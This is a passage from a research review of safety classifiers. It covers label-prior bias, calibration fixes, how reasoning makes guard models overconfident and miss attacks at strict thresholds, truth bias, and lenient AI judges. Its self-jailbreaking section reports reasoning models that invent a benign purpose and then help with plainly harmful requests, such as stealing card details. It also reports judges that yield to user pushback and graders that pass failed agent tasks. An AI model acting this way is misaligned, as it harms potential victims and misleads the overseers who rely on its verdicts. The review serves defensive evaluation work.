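| 10 attacks | 60% | 97% | 98% | 99% | 27% |
| 200 harmless, alarming topic | 10% | 68% | 76% | 88% | 3% |
| 790 ordinary | 1% | 16% | 22% | 40% | 0.2% |

Contextual calibration, batch calibration and matching to equal shares all add 200 false alarms without catching another attack. Batch calibration does so because it treats the batch's low average harm probability, 3.4%, as a bias against the word "unsafe", when the average is low mainly because attacks are rare.

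Matching to the true share causes the opposite problem. The attacks now score 27%, so the model misses all ten if the cut-off stays at 50%. A cut-off of 10% would still separate them from everything else, but the operator would have to choose it by weighing the harm each kind of error does. The operator would also need to know the true share, which is hard to estimate when attacks are rare.

Contextual calibration doesn't depend on the share of attacks, but it assumes that a classifier should rate an empty prompt as 50% likely to be safe. This suits safety work badly because an empty prompt is safe, so the correction removes a sound judgement along with any bias. Liu and colleagues tried the method on WildGuard, which gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of "safe". After the correction, WildGuard flags any prompt whose original harm probability was above 0.5%. Its average error in confidence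 fell almost to zero on two test sets that contain only harmful prompts, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on a set where more than two thirds of the prompts are safe, as one would expect from a model that now calls almost everything unsafe.

Contextual calibration has another problem with tasks that involve two texts. Zhou and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a sentence answers a question. If both are replaced with "N/A", they match, which makes the model more likely to predict that one follows from the other. On that task, contextual calibration cut the smaller PaLM 2 model's accuracy from 81% to 57%. Judging a chatbot's answer also involves two texts, the prompt and the response. Liu and colleagues found that contextual calibration made confidence less accurate on this task in seven of the nine guard models they tested, though it had helped five of six with prompts alone.

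Batch calibration made confidence less accurate on prompts in all six. The effect was worst on the two sets with only harmful prompts, where the error in Llama Guard 3's confidence rose from 8% to 25% on one and from 9% to 23% on the other. The error also rose on a set of real chatbot prompts that were mostly safe. Liu and colleagues suspect the uneven mix of labels is the cause. The mix in real traffic would usually be even more uneven.

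With some labelled data, a developer can avoid guessing the share of attacks. Zhou and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the strength of their correction, which added one percentage point of accuracy on average. To measure a model's preference for each label, Bhatt and Ivanova average the label's log probability over about 100 labelled questions with equal numbers of each answer. They then subtract that average from the label's score on new cases. On one reading test, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 59% to 88%. For a safety classifier, the method would separate the preference for a word from the rarity of harm, because the calibration set has equal numbers of harmful and benign cases even if harm is rare in real traffic.

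However, the correction rarely transfers. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the original improvement in both bias and accuracy. Only 10% of transfers to another model or prompt format succeeded, and only 22% of transfers to another dataset. A developer would therefore need to measure the preference again after rewording the policy, and might need to when facing a new kind of attack.

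### Do larger and newer models outgrow it?

The broadest study of this question, by Reif and Schwartz, is now old. They tested ten models on 279 classification tasks. The models were versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon with 7 to 40 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), both before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. One of their measures of bias was how much a model's accuracy varied with the correct label, calculated as the standard deviation of its accuracy on each label divided by its overall accuracy. A model that gets 90% of "yes" cases and 30% of "no" cases right scores 0.5 if the two are equally common.

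With two or fewer examples in the prompt, every model scored at least 0.6. Eight examples lowered the score to about 0.4, and adding more barely helped. Larger and instruction-tuned models were more even by this measure, but their average probabilities were often further from an equal split. Contextual calibration made the bias worse in instruction-tuned models. Accuracies were still fairly uneven after fine-tuning on 16 examples of the task.

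Later work suggests that the problem has shrunk but not disappeared. Bhatt and Ivanova tested 12 models from the Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Larger models usually spread their answers more evenly than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models more evenly than untuned ones. On one set of yes-or-no questions, instruction tuning cut the bias of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.41 to 0.13, on a scale where 0.5 means the model gives the same answer every time.

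But *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) still found extreme preferences for "yes" or "no" in current models, including reasoning models. Average accuracy can hide this, since a model may be nearly perfect when the right answer is "no" and nearly always wrong when it is "yes". The benchmark therefore compares models by the lower of the two accuracies. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) splits the bias into several components in models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The components differ in size, and sometimes in direction, between models. In GPT-5.4 mini, two of them were near zero without reasoning but clearly positive with it.

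These tests used arithmetic, logic, reading and moral questions. They show that recent general models can still have strong label priors, but not which label a model favours when the choices are "safe" and "unsafe".

### Which way do guard models lean?

Fine-tuning a model as a safety classifier does not make its confidence reliable. Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks and measured their expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups, weighted by group size. The lowest average errors were 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge). Several models, including Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, made most of their predictions with 90 to 100% confidence.

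Overconfidence is a different fault from favouring one label. Temperature scaling, a common treatment for overconfidence, divides the log odds by a constant. With a constant of 2, a 99.5% probability of "safe" becomes 93%, but a 50% probability stays at 50%, so no verdict changes at the default 50% threshold. *UniGuard* (2026), a newer training method, penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence, but it applies the penalty to whichever label the model chose. It therefore discourages confident false alarms as much as confident misses.

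Calibration error also doesn't show whether a model wrongly favours "safe" or "unsafe", unless the test set contains only one kind of case. On one set of harmful prompts, the error was 68% for the original Llama Guard and 59% for the permissive version of Aegis-Guard. With two labels, confidence never falls below 50%, so too little confidence can produce an error of at most 50%. Both models must therefore have confidently labelled many of those prompts safe. But some of the prompts ask for copyrighted text, which a guard model's policy may not prohibit, so part of the error could come from the policy.

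Newer measurements show more clearly which label the models favour. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared guard models on six mixed test sets and one set of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as "how to kill a mosquito". The table gives two averages over the mixed sets. Ranking quality is the area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold. F1 combines precision and recall into one score at the default cut-off of 50%.

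| Guard model | Ranking quality | F1 at the 50% cut-off | False alarms on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 77.3 | 35.3 | 2.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.3 | 78.1 | 5.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 84.1 | 75.8 | 6.8% |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.7 | 84.9 | 12.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 82.8 | 19.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.7 | 84.8 | 23.0% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 81.4 | 70.1 | 72.1% |

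ShieldGemma 2B shows the clearest lean towards benign. On one set of chatbot responses, its ranking quality was 90.9 but its F1 was only 26.2. If nearly all its flags were correct, it caught about 15% of the harmful responses, and a lower threshold would have caught many more. This lean may come partly from the test, since ShieldGemma checks one policy at a time while the benchmarks cover many kinds of harm.

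Granite Guardian 2B leans the other way and flags almost three quarters of the harmless prompts. WildGuard starts with a strong preference for "safe" but still raises many false alarms, because it reacts to alarming words. When Lek and colleagues revealed prompts to guard models a little at a time, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard often jumped from a low probability of harm to near certainty at a single phrase. Correcting for the label prior would not fix that, because the fault lies in how the models weigh evidence. The same is true of the shifts in guard models' scores that *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found when texts were reworded but kept their meaning.

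LLaDA-Guard, the model that Lek and colleagues built, avoids generating a label at all. It hides some of the words in a prompt and fills them in twice, once after being told that the prompt is safe and once after being told that it is unsafe. Its score compares how well the two attempts predict the original words:

score = log P(text | "unsafe") − log P(text | "safe")

The model doesn't choose between the words "safe" and "unsafe", so how common those words are no longer directly affects its score. Its average calibration error was 8.8%, compared with 13.8% for Qwen3Guard. But the score reflects only the evidence, not how common harmful prompts are. The default rule flags any score above zero, which assumes that harmful and harmless prompts are equally common. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the score must exceed 6.9 before a prompt is more likely to be harmful than harmless.

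## What does reasoning do to a classifier's confidence?

A label prior shifts every score by the same amount, so a developer can undo it by moving the threshold. The effect of reasoning is harder to correct, because reasoning raises some scores and lowers others. The main evidence is *Reasoning's Razor*, in which Chegini and colleagues at Apple ran the same classifiers with reasoning on and off. Reasoning usually made the classifiers more accurate, but it made them miss more harmful cases when false alarms had to be rare.

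### The experiment

The study covers two tasks. In safety classification, the models labelled user prompts from four test sets and chatbot answers from five. In hallucination detection, which used six test sets, they read a question, a source text and an answer, and decided whether the source supported the answer. The second task is a useful comparison because spotting an unsupported claim can take several steps of checking, and reasoning ought to help with that.

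The study tested eleven models. Five were ordinary chat models: Llama 3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion. Three were reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer: QwQ-32B, K2-Think, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The other three were specialized models. One was the Llama 3 8B safety classifier described earlier, which the researchers fine-tuned on about 128,000 examples with written reasoning. The other two were versions of Lynx, a hallucination detector.

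The researchers switched reasoning on in the chat models by asking for an explanation before the label. Reasoning models write one by default, so the researchers switched it off by inserting an empty block of reasoning, which made the model go straight to the label. With reasoning on or off, they calculated the score from the probabilities of the two label words.

Checks on Qwen2.5 32B suggest this was a sound way to read the score. In the published version of the paper, Chegini and colleagues report that the two label words together received more than 99% of the probability on average. Writing the labels in capitals or in lower case changed the results slightly but left a clear gap between the results with and without reasoning.

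### More accurate, but worse at a 1% false alarm rate

The table gives averages over the nine safety test sets, weighted by size.

| Model | Accuracy, reasoning on | Accuracy, reasoning off | Recall at 1% false alarms, reasoning on | Recall at 1% false alarms, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 65.8% | 54.5% | 3.6% | 21.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.7% | 80.0% | 29.5% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.9% | 78.6% | 21.7% | 33.5% |
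| Qwen2.5 14B | 81.9% | 79.4% | 30.4% | 32.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81.8% | 80.5% | 24.1% | 36.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.6% | 80.4% | 8.1% | 31.7% |
| K2-Think | 82.4% | 81.7% | 16.1% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 80.2% | 81.9% | 22.3% | 39.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 80.6% | 76.9% | 13.8% | 40.0% |

At a 1% false alarm rate, all nine models tested on safety caught more unsafe text with reasoning off, and all ten models tested on hallucinations caught more of them with reasoning off. Reasoning improved accuracy less consistently, in 16 of the 19 averages across the two tasks. On safety, the gain was under four points for every model except the smallest.

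Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B widened the gap between its recall with and without reasoning. Recall rose with reasoning off but fell by more than half with reasoning on. The fine-tuned model also ranked cases less well when it reasoned, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.855, compared with 0.884 without reasoning.

The fine-tuned model was still more accurate with reasoning on, because the 50% cut-off better suited the scores it gave with reasoning. On a moderation test set from OpenAI, it was right 81% of the time with reasoning on and 67% with it off, even though it ranked the cases better with reasoning off (0.950 against 0.921). A better cut-off would probably have closed much of that accuracy gap without reasoning.

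Allowing more false alarms narrows the gap between results with and without reasoning. At a 5% false alarm rate, the fine-tuned classifier caught 46.0% of unsafe text with reasoning and 62.6% without it. Qwen2.5 32B did equally well with and without reasoning at a 15% false alarm rate. For hallucinations, reasoning can improve detection at these rates. QwQ-32B caught 69.1% with reasoning and 65.6% without it at a 5% false alarm rate, and 84.8% and 77.4% at 15%.

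Reasoning can help even at the strictest setting, a 1% false alarm rate. On CovidQA, a hallucination test built on questions about COVID-19, it raised QwQ-32B's recall at that rate from 26.6% to 70.6%, and K2-Think and the DeepSeek model improved by similar amounts. Chegini and colleagues point out that QwQ-32B with reasoning had a false alarm rate of only 2.4% on this set even at the default threshold, so a stricter threshold had few false alarms left to remove. On HaluEval, another hallucination set, reasoning cut the same model's recall from 66.2% to 45.9%. The benefit on CovidQA also depended on the model, as reasoning lowered the smaller Lynx's recall from 68.8% to 57.4%.

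### How near-certainty costs recall

With reasoning on, most of the fine-tuned safety classifier's scores were below 10% or above 90%, even when it was wrong. With reasoning off, more scores fell between 30% and 70%, and its errors tended to be less confident.

To see how confident errors reduce recall, suppose a classifier scores 1,000 benign cases and 100 attacks, first with reasoning off and then with reasoning on.

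| Reasoning | Harm score | Benign cases | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 80% | 10 | 40 |
| Off | 60% | 140 | 35 |
| Off | 10% | 850 | 25 |
| On | 99.99% | 5 | 12 |
| On | 99.9% | 30 | 40 |
| On | 95% | 45 | 30 |
| On | 1% | 920 | 18 |

At the default cut-off of 50%, reasoning looks like a clear improvement. The classifier catches 82 attacks instead of 75, and false alarms fall from 150 to 80.

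Suppose the operator can accept at most ten false alarms, or 1% of the benign cases. With reasoning off, a threshold of 70% meets that limit and catches 40 attacks. With reasoning on, a threshold just below 99.9% would flag 35 benign cases, so the operator has to set it above 99.9%, where the classifier catches only 12 attacks. The operator misses another 70 attacks that score 95% or 99.9%, because a few dozen benign cases score just as high.

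The loss arises because reasoning raises the scores of some benign cases to the level of the attacks or above. Na (2026) points out in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* that rescaling the scores therefore cannot repair it. Extreme scores would do no damage if they left the cases in the same order. If reasoning had turned every 60% into 95% and every 80% into 99.9%, the operator could have moved the threshold to match and still caught 40 attacks.

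In that study, a reasoning guard model caught 10.1% of harmful cases at a 1% false alarm rate, while a small classifier that outputs only a label caught 44.8%. The two models also differ in architecture and size, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

Scores can also become so extreme that cases tie, and no threshold can separate a benign case from an attack with the same score. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) tested a guard model that reads both images and text and reasons before giving its verdict. The model's scores were at zero or one 99.8% of the time, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% false alarm rate.

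Guard models that don't reason can be overconfident too. Lek and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard, which classifies without reasoning, had high rates of errors made with more than 90% confidence. Turning reasoning off therefore doesn't guarantee useful confidence scores.

### Which errors did reasoning harden?

Chegini and colleagues tracked how confidence builds up by cutting the reasoning short after each word and reading the label score at that point. In one example, a user made a harmless request for a script for a 60-second YouTube video about making money with AI tools. The score for "unsafe" started at 9% and fell to almost zero while the model described a creative project. It jumped to 65% just after the word "However", and later dropped back to about 10%. When the reasoning turned to viewers who might be vulnerable to scams, the score climbed to 99% and stayed there.

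The researchers also averaged these trajectories over many false alarms. In both tasks, the average rose towards near-certainty as the reasoning went on. Some rise was inevitable because they had selected cases that ended above 50%, but the selection doesn't explain why the scores went so far past 50%.

All the safety trajectories are for benign inputs where the model's reasoning moves it towards "unsafe". They show how reasoning can turn a low-confidence false alarm into a high-confidence one. This increases missed attacks only indirectly, because the threshold for flagging inputs then has to be raised to limit false alarms. The study includes no trajectories for attacks that a model first treats as suspicious and then reasons are harmless, so it doesn't show reasoning moving a model towards "benign".

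The study contains one indirect hint of such a drift. With reasoning off, Llama 3 8B labelled 1,095 safe texts unsafe. Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning corrected 705 of these errors and introduced 63 new ones, so false alarms fell by 642. Yet the model's accuracy on the safety sets fell from 80.0% to 77.7%. If both results cover the same texts, its misses (unsafe texts labelled safe) must have risen by more than 642, which would be a shift towards "benign" at the default threshold. The evidence comes from one model without fine-tuning, and nobody traced how its reasoning produced those misses.

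Confidence may harden because the model argues for only one side. To test this, the researchers asked Llama 3 8B to list the reasons for both labels before choosing one. On one set of prompts, this raised recall at a 1% false alarm rate from 15.9% to about 21%, whichever side came first. That was only a small part of the loss, since recall was 44.0% with reasoning off.

In some guard models, the reasoning may have little influence on the verdict. When Na had a text guard model write new reasoning for the same inputs, the majority verdict changed for only about 5% of them. Na also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state to estimate how strongly it leaned towards "harmful". The estimate was about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the verdict. *Reasoning's Razor* found steep climbs instead, but these came only from false alarms and were measured on the label words rather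 than the internal state.

### Confidence in words and in label probabilities

Reasoning has a different effect on the confidence a classifier states as a number. In the test mentioned earlier of QwQ-32B's stated confidence, Chegini and colleagues also measured the label-word score under the same prompt. The table shows average recall at a 1% false alarm rate.

| Score | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
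|---|---|---|
| Probability of the label word | 16.8% | 30.6% |
| Confidence stated in words | 15.5% | 10.0% |

Reasoning lowered recall when the label-word score was used and raised it when stated confidence was used. The prompt mattered too. With reasoning on, QwQ-32B's label-word recall was only 8.1% in the main experiment, where the prompt didn't ask for a confidence number, and double that when the prompt did.

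Stated confidence was still the weaker score on average, even though it ranked cases much as the label word did (a rank correlation of 0.81 with reasoning on and 0.86 with it off). It did better on some test sets. On OpenAI's moderation set, stated confidence with reasoning on caught 29.0%, while the label word caught 6.7% with reasoning on and 23.2% with reasoning off. On four other sets, stated confidence caught nothing, probably because of the coarse steps described earlier.

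There is a simple reason why the label word becomes a poor measure of doubt after reasoning. If the model has just written that a prompt is dangerous, the next label is almost bound to be "unsafe", however weak the argument was. The score then measures how well the label follows from that particular text. A score for the case itself would average over all the reasoning the model might have written:

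P("unsafe" | case) = Σ P(reasoning | case) × P("unsafe" | case, reasoning)

Suppose a model would conclude "unsafe" in 70 runs out of 100. Its average score across all 100 runs is about 0.7, but each run gives a score near 0 or 1, and the operator sees only one run.

Results from models that read images fit this account. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compared two measures of confidence, the probability a model gives its answer and the agreement among several sampled answers. Reasoning made the probability less well calibrated in most settings. For one model on maths problems with pictures, the calibration error rose from 4.7% to 20.0%. Agreement among samples became better calibrated in all 16 combinations of model and test set that were also tested without reasoning.

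Sampling may help less with guard models. With ten runs, the score can change only in steps of ten percentage points, which is coarse for a 1% false alarm rate. Na also found that two runs of the image-reading guard model disagreed on only 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases. If nearly all runs agree, the share that answer "unsafe" will be as polarised as the label word's score.

Another option is to read the score before the reasoning ends. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) stopped a Gemini model after 90% of its reasoning and asked for an answer. The scores were still graded at that point but saturated once the model had written its answer, and accuracy did not differ significantly. The tasks weren't safety classification, so the same cutoff might not suit a guard model.

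Models that grade other models' writing also often concentrate their probability on one grade after reasoning, according to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025). Without the reasoning, the probabilities were more spread out and the judgments were often better, especially when the researchers used the average grade instead of the most likely one.

### Are reasoning models better calibrated?

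Reasoning can improve calibration, particularly when a model states its confidence in words. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim et al., 2025) compared six reasoning models with similar models that don't reason at length. Each model answered questions and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning model was better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons.

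Reasoning can improve a model's calibration even when its accuracy barely changes. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, a reasoning version of Qwen2.5 32B was right 72.7% of the time, with a calibration error of 4.2%. The ordinary version was right 71.8% of the time, with a calibration error of 12.9%. The ordinary model chose one of the top two confidence levels for more than 80% of its answers, while the reasoning model used a wider range.

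The kind of reasoning mattered. Yoon and colleagues removed the passages where the reasoning model explored alternatives or backtracked, leaving only the steps that supported its final answer. Its calibration error on TriviaQA rose from 4.2% to 16.1%, about the same as with no reasoning (15.0%). Forcing a model to continue by adding the word "Wait" did not reliably help. These results suggest that a safety classifier gains little from arguing longer for its first impression and more from seriously considering the other verdict.

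A well-calibrated classifier can still have poor recall at a strict threshold. When the researchers removed phrases such as "I think" and "maybe", the calibration error rose to 10.9%, but the model got better at giving its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones, with the area under the curve rising from 0.782 to 0.837. Conversely, a safety classifier's calibration could improve while it became no better, or even worse, at separating attacks from the few benign cases it rates most suspicious.

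*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that four reasoning models typically stated a confidence above 85%, even when they were wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best calibrated overall. The study also varied how much that model and o3-mini reasoned. On average, deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On difficult science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% and calibration error fell by 5.5%. On a set of short factual questions, however, accuracy rose only slightly and calibration error rose by much more.

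Calibration worsened most clearly on questions that a model got wrong at every reasoning depth. More reasoning raised the calibration error on these questions by 7 percentage points in o3-mini and by 2 in Claude, because the models became surer of the same wrong answers. A classifier with this fault would become surer of both its misses and its false alarms, though the study didn't test safety judgments.

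Other studies find that extra reasoning can make models overconfident. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) asked models how confident experts are in statements about climate and health. Recent reasoning models were right 48.7% of the time, and larger reasoning budgets made them more overconfident. Letting a model search for evidence raised accuracy to 89.3%, so the models probably lacked information. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that small models also became more confident with reasoning on problems designed to mislead them, but its evidence for larger models is weaker.

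Training can reduce the problem. *CALIBER* (2026) teaches a model to state its confidence both before and after reasoning. The first estimate is trained to predict how often the model solves that question, and the second to predict whether its particular answer is right. This improved calibration on mathematics and question answering with little loss of accuracy.

Having a model review its reasoning can improve or worsen its calibration, depending on the instructions. Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and asked how likely the answer was to be right. A neutral request slightly worsened calibration on average and could increase overconfidence. An explicit request to find flaws improved calibration on average, with the largest gains on the hardest questions. It helped o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident after reviewing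 its reasoning.

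## How do models reason their way to an innocent explanation?

In the false alarms that Chegini and colleagues traced, confidence grew as the reasoning went on. A missed attack could arise in the opposite way, if the model identifies the danger but then assumes a harmless purpose that nobody stated and bases its verdict on that purpose. The best evidence of this pattern comes from chatbots deciding whether to help with a request, which is a different task from classifying it. The evidence from models acting as judges is more scattered.

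### Self-jailbreaking

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied nine open reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Developers had made these models by further training existing ones on harmless reasoning tasks, such as mathematics, science and code. For one family, s1.1, they used only about 1,000 examples.

The researchers gave each model 313 plainly harmful requests, without trying to jailbreak it. GPT-5 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and any score above 1 counted as harmful. The reasoning models gave harmful answers to between 60% and 95% of the requests, compared with fewer than 5% for the models they were built from.

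Models reach an innocent explanation partly through their written reasoning. In one example, a user asked for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop. The model supposed that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though nothing in the request suggested it. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because the model supplies the kind of cover story that an attacker would otherwise have to write.

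Depending on the model, 20% to 60% of the harmful answers followed reasoning with at least one such excuse. In more than 85% of those cases, the model had also written that the request was harmful or illegal. Yong and Bach sorted 100 of these reasoning texts from five models by hand. The most common excuses included assumed benign intent, a hypothetical setting and possible good outcomes, though the mix differed between models. Yong and Bach found no phrases such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical" in the s1.1 training data, so the developers had not taught the excuses directly.

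Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, found the same pattern with 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection that includes many jailbreaks. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, the model had recognised the risk before it gave a harmful answer. For DeepSeek-R1 the figure was 93.7%. They then sorted these cases by what had overridden the warning:

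| What overrode the warning | Share of cases, across five models |
|---|---|
| The model assumed that a disclaimer made the answer acceptable | 57–59% |
| The model reinterpreted the request as benign | 37–41% |
| The model got tangled in the prompt's logic | 2–5% |

These shares are not directly comparable with Yong and Bach's, because Mao and colleagues count disclaimers as well as excuses, and because a jailbreak prompt may already contain an innocent explanation.

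Yong and Bach examined s1.1-7B to see what an excuse does inside a model. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and researchers can look for a direction in it that corresponds to a concept. Yong and Bach found one direction that separates complying with a request from refusing it, and another that separates calling a prompt unsafe from calling it safe. They then took 102 cases of self-jailbreaking that they had checked by hand. For each excuse, they left the earlier reasoning unchanged and had the model rewrite the sentence until the excuse was gone.

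On average, an excuse raised the compliance score by 3.1 and lowered the perceived harm score by 2.9. The rewritten sentences barely changed either score. Assumed benign intent lowered perceived harm the most, by 4.1, and speculation about legal exceptions lowered it the least, by 1.9. The model refused more often when the researchers pushed its internal state back towards "unsafe" just after an excuse.

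Yong and Bach found a fix that worked by retraining s1.1-7B from its original chat model with just 50 examples of reasoning about safety added to the 1,000 ordinary ones. The share of harmful answers fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss on tests of mathematics and science. On WildJailbreak it fell from 90.7% to 19.7%, so jailbreaks still worked fairly often. About 37% of the retrained model's safe outputs still contained an excuse, but the model refused anyway.

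### From answering requests to classifying them

Yong and Bach also asked the reasoning models to label the same 313 requests as safe or unsafe, and each model labelled between 95% and 99% of them unsafe. A model could therefore write an excuse for a request when asked to help with it and still label it correctly when asked to classify it.

A plausible reason for the difference is that a chatbot's training rewards helpful answers, and an excuse for a request removes an obstacle to giving one. A classifier can follow its instructions by answering "unsafe", so it doesn't need an excuse to comply. The most common failure Mao and colleagues found was answering with a disclaimer, which a classifier with only two labels can't do. Only the cases where the model reinterpreted the request, about two fifths of the total, resemble how a classifier would reason its way to "benign".

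But the labelling test was easy. All 313 requests were plainly harmful, so a model that labelled everything unsafe would have scored 100%. We can infer little from the test about ambiguous cases, where an innocent purpose is more believable. Writing an excuse might well change a classifier's verdict, too. Yong and Bach derived the perceived harm direction from a model labelling prompts, so an excuse shifts the internal state the same way as an instruction to answer "safe" does.

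It is reasonable to consider an innocent purpose, since most alarming requests are harmless, but a classifier should not count that possibility twice. Suppose 20% of the people who ask for a plan to steal card details are security testers, and the rest are thieves. The probability of harm is then 80%, which already accounts for the testers. Adding "the user may be a security tester" to the classifier's reasoning provides no new evidence, so the estimate should stay at 80%. If the classifier then assumes the user is a tester, its estimate falls to zero even though nothing new supports that assumption.

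Reasoning doesn't always lead models to the convenient answer. Harvard's D3 institute describes an experiment in which models chose between an honest and a dishonest option. They were honest about 80% of the time when they answered at once, and more often when they had to reason first. Like self-jailbreaking, this result concerns models' own behavior, not how they judge others.

### Truth bias in lie detection

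Lie detection is closer to the classifier's job, because the model has to decide whether someone else's text is innocent. People tend to judge statements truthful whether or not they are, which psychologists call truth bias. *Reasoning Isn’t Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) tested eight language models for this bias by asking them whether the writer of each of 200 hotel reviews was lying. Half the reviews were genuine and half were invented.

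In the three main pairs of models, the reasoning models called 59.3% of the reviews truthful on average, and the others called 71.0% truthful. That suggests reasoning makes models less credulous, but DeepSeek's models showed the opposite pattern. When the question was neutral, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 called 92.5% of the reviews truthful, while V3, which doesn't reason at length, called 60.0% truthful. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 52.5% and 54.0%. These figures imply that R1 caught only 10% of the invented reviews and V3 caught 44%.

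*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) repeated the task with the same three pairs. The table treats invented reviews as the target and adds sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c), calculated from the error rates. A positive c means a bias towards answering "truthful".

| Model | Reasoning model | Invented reviews caught | Genuine reviews called invented | d′ | c |
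|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Yes | 73% | 26% | 1.26 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 14% | 2% | 0.97 | 1.57 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 80% | 59% | 0.61 | −0.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | No | 45% | 27% | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 44% | 20% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | No | 50% | 47% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

In every pair, the reasoning model was better at telling the two kinds of review apart, though with 100 reviews of each kind, only the DeepSeek gap is clearly larger than chance. The OpenAI and Anthropic reasoning models were more inclined than their partners to call a review invented. R1 was less inclined to do so than V3, so it caught slightly fewer invented reviews despite being better at telling the two kinds apart. The DeepSeek pair is the closest comparison, because DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model as V3, while the two Claude models differ in size and generation.

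Asking for more thought made all six models more likely to judge reviews truthful. When Jittham asked them to reconsider their first verdict, the share of reviews judged truthful rose by 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. Asking them to list the reasons on both sides and then decide raised it by 2.5 to 7.5 points. Changes this small could be chance in any one model, but they went in the same direction in all six. In the earlier test on unsafe text, however, listing the reasons for both labels slightly improved Llama 3 8B's recall.

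Jittham also had the user contradict the model's verdict, whether it was "truthful" or "deceptive". The models switched from "deceptive" to "truthful" more readily than the reverse. The share of items judged truthful rose by 4 to 15 points, and the share of invented reviews that o3 caught fell from 73% to 55%. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, tested four newer models on 700 statements, including court testimony and interviews with students who denied cheating. The models were right 54.6% of the time and judged 58.3% of the statements truthful. The researchers also varied the instructions, giving the models one of seven theories of how people lie. Accuracy stayed between 50.9% and 58.8%, but the share judged truthful ranged from 32.2%, under the theory that liars avoid details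 anyone could check, to 88.1%, under the theory that people are honest by default. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the most accurate model and the most inclined to judge statements truthful.

Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gave the models a rule for what to answer when a statement reveals little, but no new information about the statement. A safety policy could work the same way on ambiguous cases. A policy that tells the classifier to assume good faith may make it miss more attacks without making it less able to recognise them.

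*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) grouped the explanations that a Mistral model wrote for its errors. When the model accepted a lie, it rarely considered whether the writer meant to deceive. It most often cited an honest tone, expressions of emotion, or consistency and coherence. A careful liar can supply all of these, so a judge that counts them as evidence of innocence will miss careful liars in particular.

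Text alone gives few clues to lying, so a default assumption can strongly affect the judgment. Many harmful prompts are much easier to recognise than lies. Truth bias is therefore a better guide to how classifiers may treat disguised or ambiguous harm than to how they treat openly harmful requests.

### Lenient graders

Models that grade other models' work often lean towards approval. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges that decide whether an AI agent operating a computer has finished its task. Most recognised nearly all the successes but missed many failures. Accepting an incomplete task as a success made up two thirds of all errors and at least 48% of each judge's. A smaller group, including GPT-5.2 and a Claude Haiku model, caught more failures but also rejected more successes.

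*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes code-review graders that give too much credit for clear names, tidy structure and helpful comments, and too little weight to what the code will do when it runs. One grader gave a piece of code 4 out of 5 where a human gave it 2. The paper also describes a grader that made the opposite error, failing an agent for not mentioning a stray piece of punctuation.

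Judges also differ widely on questions of safety. *aipsy-judge* (2026) had three leading models grade how chatbots handle psychologically sensitive conversations. In conversations about a crisis, the Gemini judge flagged 9.7% of the chatbot's turns as failures, and the Claude judge flagged 30.8%. On the safety of advice, the figures were 1.5% and 15.3%. The two judges can't have applied the same standard, though the flag rates alone don't show which was right. The Gemini judge also gave its own model's answers an average score of 4.14, compared with 3.16 from the other two judges.

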